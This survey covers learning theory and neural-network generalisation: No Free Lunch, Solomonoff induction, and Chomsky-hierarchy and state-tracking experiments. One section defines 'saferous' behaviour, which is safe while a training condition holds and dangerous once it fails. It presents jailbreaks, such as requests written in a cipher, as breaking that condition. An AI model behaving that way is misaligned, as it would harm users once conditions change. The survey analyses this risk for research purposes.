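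In their example n and k are both 19, and only remainders after division by 19 count. The learner sees f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit, with about 15 quintillion for each possible value of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0. But the cubic rule

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits, like the rival continuations of 2, 4, 6, 8. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 more than −361, a multiple of 19, so the cubic rule gives 9.

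The guarantee for finite lists does not favour f(x) = x. That rule belongs to the list of rules ax + b, which has 19² = 361 members. The cubic rule belongs to the list of rules x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361, so the formula requires the same number of examples for both. The cubic list looks contrived, but that does not affect the formula. A general preference for low-degree polynomials would not solve the problem either, since it does badly on other easily described functions, such as rounding each input down to a multiple of ten.

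### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with earlier problems doesn't tell a learner which rules to expect, because the same count can be repeated one level up. Suppose the learner faces a series of problems, each with its own function, and has seen the first few functions in full. Give every possible function a number. The list of which function belongs to which problem is then a function from problems to numbers, and the learner has seen only some of its values. By the same count, among the lists that fit what the learner has seen, every function appears equally often as the next entry.

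They also apply this to evolution. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 values. Each day they all get one input, and a creature survives only if its function gives the right answer. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those inputs. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 will get through a fourth day with a new input. Selection does better only if the right function was over-represented at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the right function often is over-represented in nature, because molecules fall more easily into arrangements that compute simple functions.

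The counting shows that data alone cannot account for learning's frequent success in the real world, but it does not show that all functions are equally likely there.

### "Saferous" and Goodman's riddle

Ebtekar and colleagues apply this ambiguity to safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and fails at some point in use. They define "saferous" to mean "safe while E, dangerous otherwise". Every safe response in training is also saferous, so the training data fit both descriptions equally well. Most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules, can be seen as making such a condition fail. For example, if E is "the request is in ordinary language", a user can make E false by writing in a cipher.

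The word is modelled on "grue", from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. All emeralds examined before that date are both green and grue. They therefore support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two statements conflict about all other emeralds.

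Goodman argued that "grue" needs a date in its definition, and so seems more complicated than "green", only when one starts with "green" and "blue". The same holds for safety. Let "dangersafe" mean dangerous while E holds and safe otherwise. For someone who starts with "saferous" and "dangersafe", "safe" is the word that needs a condition in its definition, because it means saferous while E holds and dangersafe otherwise. A preference for simple rules will therefore favour safe over saferous behaviour only in a language where "safe" is simpler to define.

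### Prediction with all programs

Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that favours simple rules and measures simplicity by the length of a computer program. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous. It predicts a sequence of bits (0s and 1s), one at a time.

The method starts from a universal computer, which can run any program. Let the program be a series of coin flips. Any particular program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its chance. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

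M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. After the string x, the predicted probability of a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). A program that contradicts the data drops out of the sum, and the others contribute according to their weights. M is also a mixture, or weighted average, of predictors, and every computable predictor has some positive weight in it.

The standard measure of success is log loss. A predictor that gave probability r to the bit that occurred loses log₂(1/r) bits. It loses nothing if it was certain and right, one bit if it gave a probability of a half, and about ten bits if it gave one in a thousand. Over a whole string x, these losses add up to log₂(1/M(x)) for M. Now take any predictor ν with weight w in the mixture. M(x) is a sum of positive terms that include wν(x), so M(x) ≥ wν(x), and taking logarithms gives

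loss of M ≤ loss of ν + log₂(1/w).

If ν has a program of ℓ bits, its weight w is about 2^(−ℓ), so M's total log loss exceeds ν's by at most about ℓ bits. This bound holds for every string of any length. The proof requires no assumption about the source of the data, so training and use need not share a distribution.

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the whole sequence. Then M(x) is at least 2^(−100) for every opening x of the sequence, so M loses at most 100 bits in total. Guessing by coin would lose a billion bits on a sequence of a billion bits. Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of a half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, likewise say that the number of errors is below the length of the shortest program. They also state Solomonoff's theorem for sources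 that are partly random. If the shortest program for the source has 100 bits, the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones add up, on average, to at most 100 ln 2, or about 69, over the infinite sequence, so the differences must shrink towards zero.

These bounds limit how many errors M makes but not when it makes them, so M could be right for a million steps and wrong on the next.

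### Simplicity relative to what a learner already has

A hundred bits of extra loss is small, but specialised predictors can have very long programs. If a forecasting program contains a gigabyte of past records, the bound allows M's loss to exceed the program's by eight billion bits. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving every program access to q, a store of all the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. M^q(x) is then the probability that a random program with access to q prints x.

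Simplicity now depends on q, and they prefer the term "accessibility". Information is accessible if a short instruction is enough to reach it. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, and a compressed file is shorter. A one-line download command is enough on a computer with an internet connection, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for somebody who has a copy at hand.

Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor p. Let I_q(p : x) be the reduction in M^q's loss on the data x if p's own code were added to the store. Then, up to a constant that depends only on the choice of reference computer,

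loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ I_q(p : x).

This is because a learner with p's code in its store can run p, so it does nearly as well as p. The advantage of p over M^q is therefore at most what M^q would gain from p's code, which is I_q(p : x).

For example, suppose the data are the results of 1,000 coin tosses. A rival with the results written into its code loses nothing, while M^q loses about 1,000 bits, and all of that advantage is information about the data. If the rival's code instead contains a gigabyte of random numbers unrelated to the data, the older bound allows it an advantage of eight billion bits, but the new one allows it almost none.

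A further theorem shows that if a program of r bits writes the rival's code, using q and any amount of randomness, then on average that code contains at most about r bits of information about x beyond what q provides. So if human designers are themselves computable processes, they cannot make a predictor much better than M^q through ingenuity alone.

In reply to the No Free Lunch theorems, Ebtekar and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure M^q will predict accurately, but they prove that no realistic alternative would do much better.

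### Objections

The choice of programming language affects all these probabilities. Defenders cite the invariance theorem, by which the shortest programs for the same string in two universal languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that if the two languages are chosen after seeing the sequence, the ratio between the probabilities they give it can be anything. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that any language the learner can use is already in the store q, where a short pointer can reach it.

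That reply is convincing for long-run performance, but less so for a single prediction. A 20-bit difference between two languages is negligible over a billion predictions, but it changes the odds between two rules by a factor of about a million. If both rules fit all the data so far, as safe and saferous do, the first prediction in the new situation depends entirely on those odds.

Another objection is that Solomonoff induction is not computable. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can have M's guarantee. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most a half. This sequence is computable, so some program predicts it perfectly, but the predictor's log loss is at least one bit at every step.

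The usual answer is to approximate M by limiting the length and running time of the programs. Sterkenburg replies that the user must stop at some point and act on the current approximation. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that the standard answers to the two objections conflict. Defenders excuse the choice of language because different Solomonoff priors come to agree as data accumulate, and they excuse incomputability because computable approximations exist, but these approximations do not always come to agree. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that M^q is not a practical algorithm and use it to describe learning with unlimited computing time.

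Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the theory cannot justify a preference for simplicity, and that it really assumes effectiveness, roughly that a computer could produce the patterns in the data. The proof of the bound supports him, because it uses only the fact that ν has some positive weight and would work just as well if some long programs had more weight than short ones. The weights do affect the size of the allowance, and since they cannot add up to more than 1, most of an infinite list of predictors must have very small ones. But this does not determine which predictors should get the larger weights. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that "simplicity" can describe any preference, because for any prior there is a code in which the predictors it weights most heavily are short. They defend short programs as the predictors a learner could actually have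 found.

Sterkenburg is equally doubtful that the ideal can guide practice. Any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal computer and limits. The claim that neural networks approximate it therefore means little until someone specifies which version they approximate and how closely.

### Evidence from trained networks

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. When the training sequences are the outputs of random programs, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture over those programs. In theory, a network trained on enough of these sequences would therefore approach Solomonoff induction, if it can represent the mixture and training converges to it. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic.

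The researchers generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They trained RNNs, LSTMs, transformers, and RNNs with an added stack or tape. Larger networks generally predicted better, and predictions were worse for sequences produced by longer programs. The ideal loss is uncomputable, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on it, based on the lengths of the programs that produced the sequences. All the networks beat this bound, which the researchers describe as loose.

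The networks came closest to ideal prediction on a simpler source, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols before it. The best possible mixture for this source is computable, and the largest transformer and LSTM matched its performance. This is good evidence that networks can learn to predict like a mixture over a restricted class of programs.

The evidence that the networks learned anything universal is weaker. Transformers trained on program outputs gained only a little accuracy on the 15 tasks from Delétang and colleagues. Transformers trained on the simpler source or on those tasks failed when tested on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes such failures to the positional encoding. Whatever their cause, the failures are a large departure from the ideal, because M's bound holds at every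 length.

It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the networks. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) also trains models on the output of random programs, drawn from as broad a class as is practical. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), the program generator supplies the structure in work of this kind, and the training is ordinary optimisation. More computing power improves the solution to the same prediction problem but does not introduce a mixture over programs. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude instead that when these networks generalise well, part of the explanation must be a bias they had before training, because by No Free Lunch even training data drawn from Solomonoff's prior do not determine behaviour on unseen inputs.

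There is some direct evidence of such a bias. Mingard and colleagues gave networks random parameters and recorded which functions they computed. A function's frequency fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K was its complexity measured by a common compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but objects to treating the algorithm as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior. He thinks the experiment identifies one particular bias, and that researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

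*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that keeping a network's parameters small already acts as a strong preference for short programs. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) links transformer parameters to programs and proves that certain measures of a transformer's description length are close to optimal in the limit. Both results concern which networks a training objective would favour. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether practical training finds those networks.

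The evidence is even thinner for large language models. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites a 2025 experiment by Wan and Mei, who found that fine-tuning helped models more when they had predicted the examples badly. This is consistent with Solomonoff induction, but almost any learner has more to gain from examples it gets wrong.

### Small average errors and rare failures

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) asked how much of the guarantee still holds if a network comes close to the ideal. They measure closeness by η, the extra log loss of the approximate predictor, averaged over the environments (sources of sequences) in the training mixture.

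The damage is small on average. When environments are drawn with the same weights as in training, the expected increase in total squared error is at most η ln 2. But in a single environment of weight w, the increase can be of order η/w. Under Solomonoff's prior, w is about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the environment's shortest program, so the possible damage grows exponentially with K.

Their proof uses a predictor that fails only after a rare opening. Suppose the opening has a probability of one in a million under the training mixture. The predictor matches the ideal one, except that along one particular continuation of this opening, its next 1,000 predictions are 50/50 guesses. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening is so rare that the average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. But in an environment that always produces this opening and continuation, all 1,000 predictions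 are guesses, and their squared errors add up to 500. If that environment also has a weight of one in a million, the ideal predictor's total squared error there would be at most about 14.

Like the saferous system, this predictor is almost perfect by any average measure but useless once a rare condition holds. Li and Teng prove that such predictors exist within any given distance of the ideal, but leave open how often training produces one. They suggest the result helps explain why models with excellent benchmark scores do badly in rare environments.

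Developers can protect a rare family of tasks by giving it a larger share λ of the training data. The excess error on that family is then at most of the order of log₂(1/λ) + η/λ. If η is 0.001, raising λ from one in a million to one in a hundred reduces this sum from about 1,020 to about 6.7. This works only for families the developers have thought of. When the predictor learns from a finite sample, Li and Teng's results cover only test sequences of the same length as those in training, and they name longer sequences as an open problem.

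### What the ideal would assure

Even the exact ideal would give only limited assurance of safety. Its most practical use would be to distinguish faults in the algorithm from faults in the data. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that tells water birds from land birds by the background. If M^q would avoid this mistake given the same images, a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid it too. If M^q would make the same mistake, no improvement to the algorithm will help, and the developers need to identify and supply the knowledge about birds that they have and the system lacks. Nobody can compute M^q, so this diagnosis has to rest on estimates.

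M^q would not rule out saferous behaviour. Suppose the saferous rule takes 20 more bits to write than the safe one, so that the initial odds are about a million to one in favour of the safe rule. Every training example in which E holds fits both rules equally well, so no number of such examples would change the odds. Only examples in which E fails can change them. There are also many possible conditions E, and each has its own share of the probability.

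If M's input so far is all 0s, its probability for a 1 at the next step tends to zero as the run grows, because a program that switches at exactly that step needs more and more bits to specify when. But Ebtekar and colleagues show that if the long run of 0s is in the store and the learner starts a new sequence, the probability of an initial 1 stays above a fixed positive level, however long the run was. This is because a short program that prints 1 is always available, and nothing in the new sequence has yet contradicted it.

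The guarantee also concerns probabilities, but an agent has to act. If M^q must predict either 0 or 1 at every step, a version of Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which every prediction is wrong, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, since building it requires the incomputable M^q, but they have no general bound for such decisions.

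Some researchers treat the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal predictor as useful for safety. If the best possible predictor cannot be sure what an untried action will do, a highly capable agent has a reason to avoid it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite two proposals (Cohen and Hutter, 2020; Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) for using this uncertainty to keep such agents from taking dangerous new courses of action on their own.

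## Experiments across the Chomsky hierarchy

Delétang and colleagues tested whether a task's level on the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which neural network architectures will generalise to inputs longer than those in training. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. About 6,300 were for the main comparison of five architectures, and the rest were for side experiments, such as tests of the effect of size.

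### The tasks and their levels

In every task, the network reads an input string and must then produce an output string. For Parity Check, the output is a single symbol indicating whether the input contains an even number of b's. For Reverse String, it is the input backwards, and for Duplicate String, it is the input twice in a row. For Binary Addition, it is the sum of two binary numbers. For Bucket Sort, it is the input's symbols, of which there are only five kinds, in sorted order.

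The researchers avoided yes-or-no recognition because it is hard to choose strings outside the language. They also rejected next-symbol prediction, the usual way to train language models, because the right probabilities depend on the length of the string. For example, if a palindrome of a's and b's starts with a, the second symbol must be a when the length is two, but is a or b with equal probability when the length is three. A network that had learned the right probabilities for short strings would therefore give wrong ones for longer strings. This problem disappears if each input has exactly one correct output.

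The researchers placed each task at a level by describing an automaton that could carry out the mapping. Parity Check needs two states, Reverse String needs a stack and Duplicate String needs a tape, as do the corresponding languages of parity, palindromes and doubled words. Binary Addition also needs a tape, because the machine has to match the digits of two numbers received one after the other. Bucket Sort needs five counters, one for each symbol, which a single stack cannot provide, so the task counts as context-sensitive. Some placements rest on weaker arguments. For example, the researchers class taking a binary square root as context-sensitive because the usual digit-by-digit methods involve multiplication, but this does not rule out a method that needs less memory.

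Four tasks are regular, four are context-free and seven are context-sensitive. All the context-free tasks are deterministic, so a stack machine can do them without guessing.

### Networks with a stack or a tape

The researchers compared five architectures: a plain RNN, an LSTM, a transformer and two RNNs with an external memory. They included the last two so that the comparison would have a network for each kind of automaton.

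The Stack-RNN has a stack in which each cell holds eight numbers. At every step the RNN reads the top cell and assigns weights to three actions: push, pop and do nothing. An ordinary stack machine chooses one action, but gradient descent needs a network whose behaviour changes smoothly with its parameters, so the Stack-RNN mixes the results of all three in proportion to their weights. If it gives push a weight of 0.9 and doing nothing a weight of 0.1, each cell's new value is 0.9 times what it would be after a push plus 0.1 times what it was before.

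The Tape-RNN mixes five actions in the same way. It can write and then move left, move right or stay, or it can jump left or right without writing. It also receives extra blank symbols after the input, which give it time to work on the tape before answering. A jump covers the length of the input, so after writing a string the network can return to the start in one action. This is convenient for duplicating a string, and a tape without jumps might not have done as well.

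### Results

The researchers trained each network for a million steps, using 128 newly generated strings of 1 to 40 symbols at each step. They then tested it on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. A network's score is the percentage of output symbols it gets right, averaged over the test lengths. The researchers counted 90 per cent or more as success. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which set the initial parameters, and reported the best result. Guessing scores 50 per cent on most tasks and 20 per cent on those with five possible symbols, such as Bucket Sort.

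| Task | Level | RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity Check | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse String | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Binary Addition | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

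In the first four rows, the results for the networks built on a plain RNN follow the hierarchy closely. Across all 15 tasks, the RNN solved only the four regular ones. The Stack-RNN solved those and three of the four context-free tasks. The Tape-RNN solved every task the Stack-RNN did, plus four of the seven context-sensitive tasks.

The LSTM solved the regular tasks and Bucket Sort, which fits the theory that its memory cell can count. The transformer's results do not follow the hierarchy, since it solved Bucket Sort but failed at parity, which needs only two states. Its only other success was Even Pairs, a regular task that amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols are the same.

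No architecture solved Binary Multiplication; the Tape-RNN scored highest, at 58.5. Delétang and colleagues point out that the number of steps the task takes grows with the square of the input length, and none of these networks could perform that many. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by memory and sets no limit on time, so a task's level does not indicate this kind of difficulty. All the networks also failed at binary square roots and at Solve Equation, a context-free task in which the network must find an unknown number.

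In a side experiment, a network with a more elaborate, nondeterministic stack failed at most tasks beyond the regular level but scored 100 per cent on Missing Duplicate, a context-sensitive task in which one symbol of a doubled string is hidden. It still scored 100 per cent when the researchers cut its stack down to a single cell. They suspect that the network encoded the information in the numbers in that cell.

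### Unfamiliar positions

Delétang and colleagues blamed most of the transformer's failures on unfamiliar positional encodings. This explains why the transformer did best on tasks in which most positions do not matter, but not why it failed on parity. The order of the symbols does not affect parity, and the transformer failed on that task even without positional encodings.

A year later, much of the same team tested the explanation in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2023). They kept the training strings short but labelled their symbols with random positions between 1 and 2,048, in increasing order. For example, a string of four symbols might receive positions 17, 301, 950 and 1,800. This exposes the network to large position values during training, and it learns to rely only on their order.

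The best version of this method raised the transformer's score from 62.3 to 95.1 on Reverse String and from 56.5 to 100 on Missing Duplicate, so unfamiliar positions were the main obstacle on those tasks. Scores rose to 75.1 on Duplicate String and 64.5 on Binary Addition, which still count as failures, and parity stayed near chance at 52.6. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) draws the positions from a continuous range instead of whole numbers and also reports better length generalisation.

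A transformer's score also depends on how it produces its output. In the main experiment, it produced all output symbols at once. In another of the 2022 experiments, it produced them one at a time, with its earlier output available as input. Its score on Duplicate String rose from 52.8 to 100 and its score on Bucket Sort fell from 91.9 to 40.4, although neither task's level in the hierarchy had changed.

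### The claim about scale

Delétang and colleagues also suggested that larger transformers and more data would not help. They trained transformers with 5 to 25 layers for between 100,000 and 10 million steps, and scores generally did not improve. The best score on parity was 52.0. The best on Reverse String was 61.6, from one of the smallest networks. They concluded that the hierarchy implies "a hard limit on scaling laws", the regular patterns by which language models improve with size and data. They limited this conclusion to standard training conditions and said they could not rule out success after much longer training.

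That 2022 claim has not held up as a general statement. The researchers varied model size and training time but kept the positional encoding and maximum training length fixed. Ruoss and colleagues later solved Reverse String with short training strings and no increase in model size, so the earlier plateau on that task came from the encoding, not the task's level in the hierarchy.

Scale does help on some tests of length generalisation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of different sizes, with hundreds of random seeds per size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. The smallest networks never succeeded. Among larger ones, most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and the proportion that succeeded grew steadily with size. This test was easier than generalising from 40 symbols to 500. The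 networks also received hints that marked matching digits, and they wrote the answer in reverse order.

According to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), earlier proofs show that transformers with a fixed number of layers can express all the "solvable" regular languages, including parity. The transformer's failure at parity is therefore a failure of learning. If a standard conjecture about circuits holds, no fixed number of layers is enough for some harder regular languages at every input length. Transformers can express all regular languages if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

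One response is to run the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. *PAR* (2026) does this with pretrained language models, but repetition alone is not enough. When the researchers trained the models only on final answers and let the size of the internal state drift, accuracy fell when inputs were more than slightly longer than those in training. Their method adds training targets for the intermediate states and keeps the size of the state steady.

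### What the best run shows and hides

Delétang and colleagues reported the best run because a single success proves that gradient descent can find a solution for that architecture and task. But the best run is weak evidence of how well one trained network will do. The Tape-RNN's best score on Binary Addition was 100, but its average over seeds was 74.3. The transformer's best score on Bucket Sort was 91.9, and its average was 35.7. In Ruoss and colleagues' tables, the transformer scored 91.9 with one of five position encodings, and its best scores with the other four were between 23.7 and 38.8.

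The architectures also had unequal numbers of attempts, because the researchers took the best score across both seeds and other training settings. Each task had 30 runs for the RNN, 150 for the transformer and 180 for the Tape-RNN. If each run has a five per cent chance of success, at least one of 30 runs will succeed about 79 per cent of the time, and at least one of 150 almost always will. The transformer's larger number of runs therefore makes its failures more convincing and its two successes less convincing.

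Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that averages can also mislead, because an average score of 60 may come from a mix of perfect and useless networks, none of which scores near 60. The same split occurs outside artificial tasks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites evidence that language models of the same size either reliably solve or entirely fail many tasks, depending on the random seed.

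The 90 per cent threshold is lenient too. On a task with two possible answers, a network that was perfect up to length 420 and guessed on longer inputs would score 91.3 per cent and count as a success. Most of the recurrent networks' successes were at or very near 100 per cent, so a stricter threshold would change little for them. But at 97 per cent, the transformer would have solved nothing, and the Stack-RNN and Tape-RNN would each have solved one fewer context-free task.

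All the failures occurred under one general training setup, and changing that setup can matter a great deal. For example, the Stack-RNN solved Reverse String after training on strings of up to 40 symbols, but failed when the training strings had fewer than 10. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that an architecture might solve some task above its apparent level or fail at one on or below it, and that a failed network might have worked with parameters that their training did not find.

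### Networks trained as recognisers

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* returned to recognition, training RNNs, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings from 18 languages, many adapted from the 2022 tasks.

Half of the negative examples were random strings, and the other half were made by editing strings that belong to the language. A few insertions, deletions or replacements usually produce a string that resembles those in the language but does not belong to it. For each language, the networks were trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500.

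They also separated two questions that the 2022 study had combined. To measure inductive bias, they used only short strings to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, and they averaged accuracy over ten runs. To find out what an architecture could learn at all, they used strings of up to 80 symbols for these decisions and took the best of 40 runs. They call the second a test of expressivity, though strictly it gives only a lower bound.

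The results on parity agree with those of 2022. The best transformer reached 60 per cent, and the best RNN and LSTM reached 100. The RNN and LSTM also did better than the transformer on most languages. No architecture was perfect on any language outside the regular languages and Majority, the context-free language of strings with more 1s than 0s.

Other results differed from those of 2022. On Even Pairs, the transformer averaged 99 per cent, the LSTM 83 and the RNN 60. In 2022 both recurrent networks had been perfect in every run and the transformer had averaged 67.7. On Bucket Sort, the best transformer reached only 88 per cent and the best LSTM 83, so neither repeated its earlier success. None of the networks was perfect at Cycle Navigation, which requires working out the final position after a series of moves around a ring. They often accepted strings that had the right form but ended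 with the wrong position. In 2022 the RNN and LSTM had solved a version in which they only had to give the position.

The change from producing outputs to recognising strings may explain some of these differences, because a recogniser must also check that the string has the right form. But the new networks also had five layers and learned from a fixed set of 10,000 strings, while each network in the 2022 study saw 128 million newly generated ones.

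The accuracies are not directly comparable either. Half the test strings belong to the language, and another quarter are random strings, most of them easy to reject. A network that accepted every string that looked roughly right would therefore score about 75 per cent. The 95 per cent that several networks reached on context-sensitive languages thus does not show that they had nearly learned the rule.

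The researchers found that sensitivity, the tendency of the right answer to change when one symbol changes, explained some of the transformer's results better than the language's level in the hierarchy. In parity, changing any symbol reverses the answer, while in Even Pairs only the first and last symbols matter. Both languages are at the same level and need very little memory, but the transformer did badly on parity and almost perfectly on Even Pairs.

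### State tracking in newer recurrent models

Plain RNNs and LSTMs did well in both sets of experiments, but they are slow to train on long texts because each step has to wait for the one before. Developers have therefore turned to linear RNNs, which include state-space models such as Mamba. These have a simpler update that allows computers to process all positions in parallel during training:

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t).

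Here h_t is the network's state after it reads the symbol x_t. The matrix A and the vector b may depend on the symbol but not on the state. Researchers test such models on state tracking, which means updating an automaton's state after each symbol. Parity is the simplest interesting case.

Many linear RNNs fail even at parity. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the numbers by which A can multiply the state. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and the input is a long run of 1s. If A is 0.9 and b is 1, the state goes through 1, 1.9 and 2.71 and approaches 10. The changes eventually become too small for the computer to store, and from then on the state is the same after an odd number of 1s as after an even number. If A is −1 and b is 1, the state alternates between 1 and 0, as the two-state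 automaton does.

Mamba and another linear RNN, DeltaNet, allowed only multipliers between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues proved that no such network can solve parity at every length if it stores numbers with finite precision. They then extended the range to include multipliers from −1 to 1, without adding computation. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 256. With the wider range, Mamba's score on parity rose from 0 to 1 and DeltaNet's from 0.017 to 1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

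Arithmetic modulo 5 was harder. DeltaNet's score rose from 0.314 to 0.971, but Mamba's reached only 0.241. Mamba's low score also matches a theorem that networks with real diagonal matrices, like Mamba's, cannot count modulo any number that is not a power of two. Networks that multiply together enough matrices of DeltaNet's kind, however, can provably recognise every regular language.

#### Learning the automaton and hiding it

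A network that can represent the right automaton may still fail to use it. In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) trained linear RNNs on a task like following a ball hidden under one of five cups. Each move either swaps two cups or shifts all five around a ring. After training on 32 moves, the networks were perfect at that length but at chance after 512. When Howe removed one term, b, from the architecture and retrained it, the networks were still perfect after 512 moves.

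Howe then set b to zero in networks that had been trained with it, without retraining them. Accuracy on long inputs returned in 18 of 20 runs, across parity and three cup-and-ball tasks. The networks had learned the right automaton, but b added a growing disturbance that hid it. This was a small study of one architecture, and the repair worked reliably only in the smallest networks that could do each task. Networks that counted modulo 3 usually failed at length 512 even without b.

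#### Errors that never shrink

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives a more general reason why linear RNNs lose track of their state. A linear RNN computing parity might store "even" as 0 and "odd" as 1. Reading two 1s should then leave the state unchanged. The combined effect of the two steps has the form h → ah + c. It must send 0 to 0, so c is 0, and 1 to 1, so a is 1. Every other value therefore also stays where it is. If a small error has moved the state from 0 to 0.03, reading two 1s leaves it at 0.03.

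New errors then add to the old ones. If the state drifts by 0.001 per step in one direction, it reaches the midpoint between "even" and "odd" after 500 steps. A plain RNN applies a curved function at each step, which can pull a state of 0.03 back towards 0.

Chung and colleagues trained 13 architectures on inputs of up to 60 symbols and recorded the longest input, up to 1,000 symbols, on which accuracy was still at least 90 per cent. The table gives some of their results for one and two layers, with a dash where training failed.

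| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Reordering three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Plain RNN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

All the models in the table except the plain RNN have linear updates of the kind covered by the proof. Some of them lasted to 1,000 symbols, but this does not contradict the proof, because a small enough drift takes a long time to cause errors. The one-layer token-gated RNN tracked three objects for 500 steps but no further. It would probably have passed a test that ended at 500 steps, as the 2022 test did.

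*State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a smaller scale. After training on 16 symbols, plain RNNs stayed above 96 per cent accuracy at every length up to 64 on three tasks, while Mamba and a transformer became less accurate as the inputs got longer.

#### From small tasks to language models

A model that tracks states better might also be a better language model. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative multipliers. They prove that models combining the two kinds of layer can express some problems related to running code that neither kind can express alone.

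The hybrid reached the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49 per cent less training text. On a long-document test with inputs of about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9. The hybrid scored 85.0 with a different method of adapting it to long inputs.

The evidence does not yet show that state tracking caused these gains. The theory suggests an advantage on code, but the hybrid at first scored lower there than the transformer, 17.1 against 19.6. After further training it was slightly ahead, at 32.9 against 32.1. Merrill and colleagues offer a theory of why greater expressivity should make training more efficient even on unrelated tasks, but the experiment changed the whole type of layer, so it did not isolate the effect of expressivity.

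Ordinary text also differs from these tasks because it often leaves the current state uncertain. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) cites experiments in which standard linear RNNs struggle with this uncertainty.

### The hierarchy as a ruler

The hierarchy is a good guide to which tasks a network cannot do because it lacks memory. A network with a fixed number of states cannot reverse strings of every length, no matter how it is trained. The 2022 experiments also show that adding the missing kind of memory can make a task learnable, which is the strongest evidence in the hierarchy's favour.

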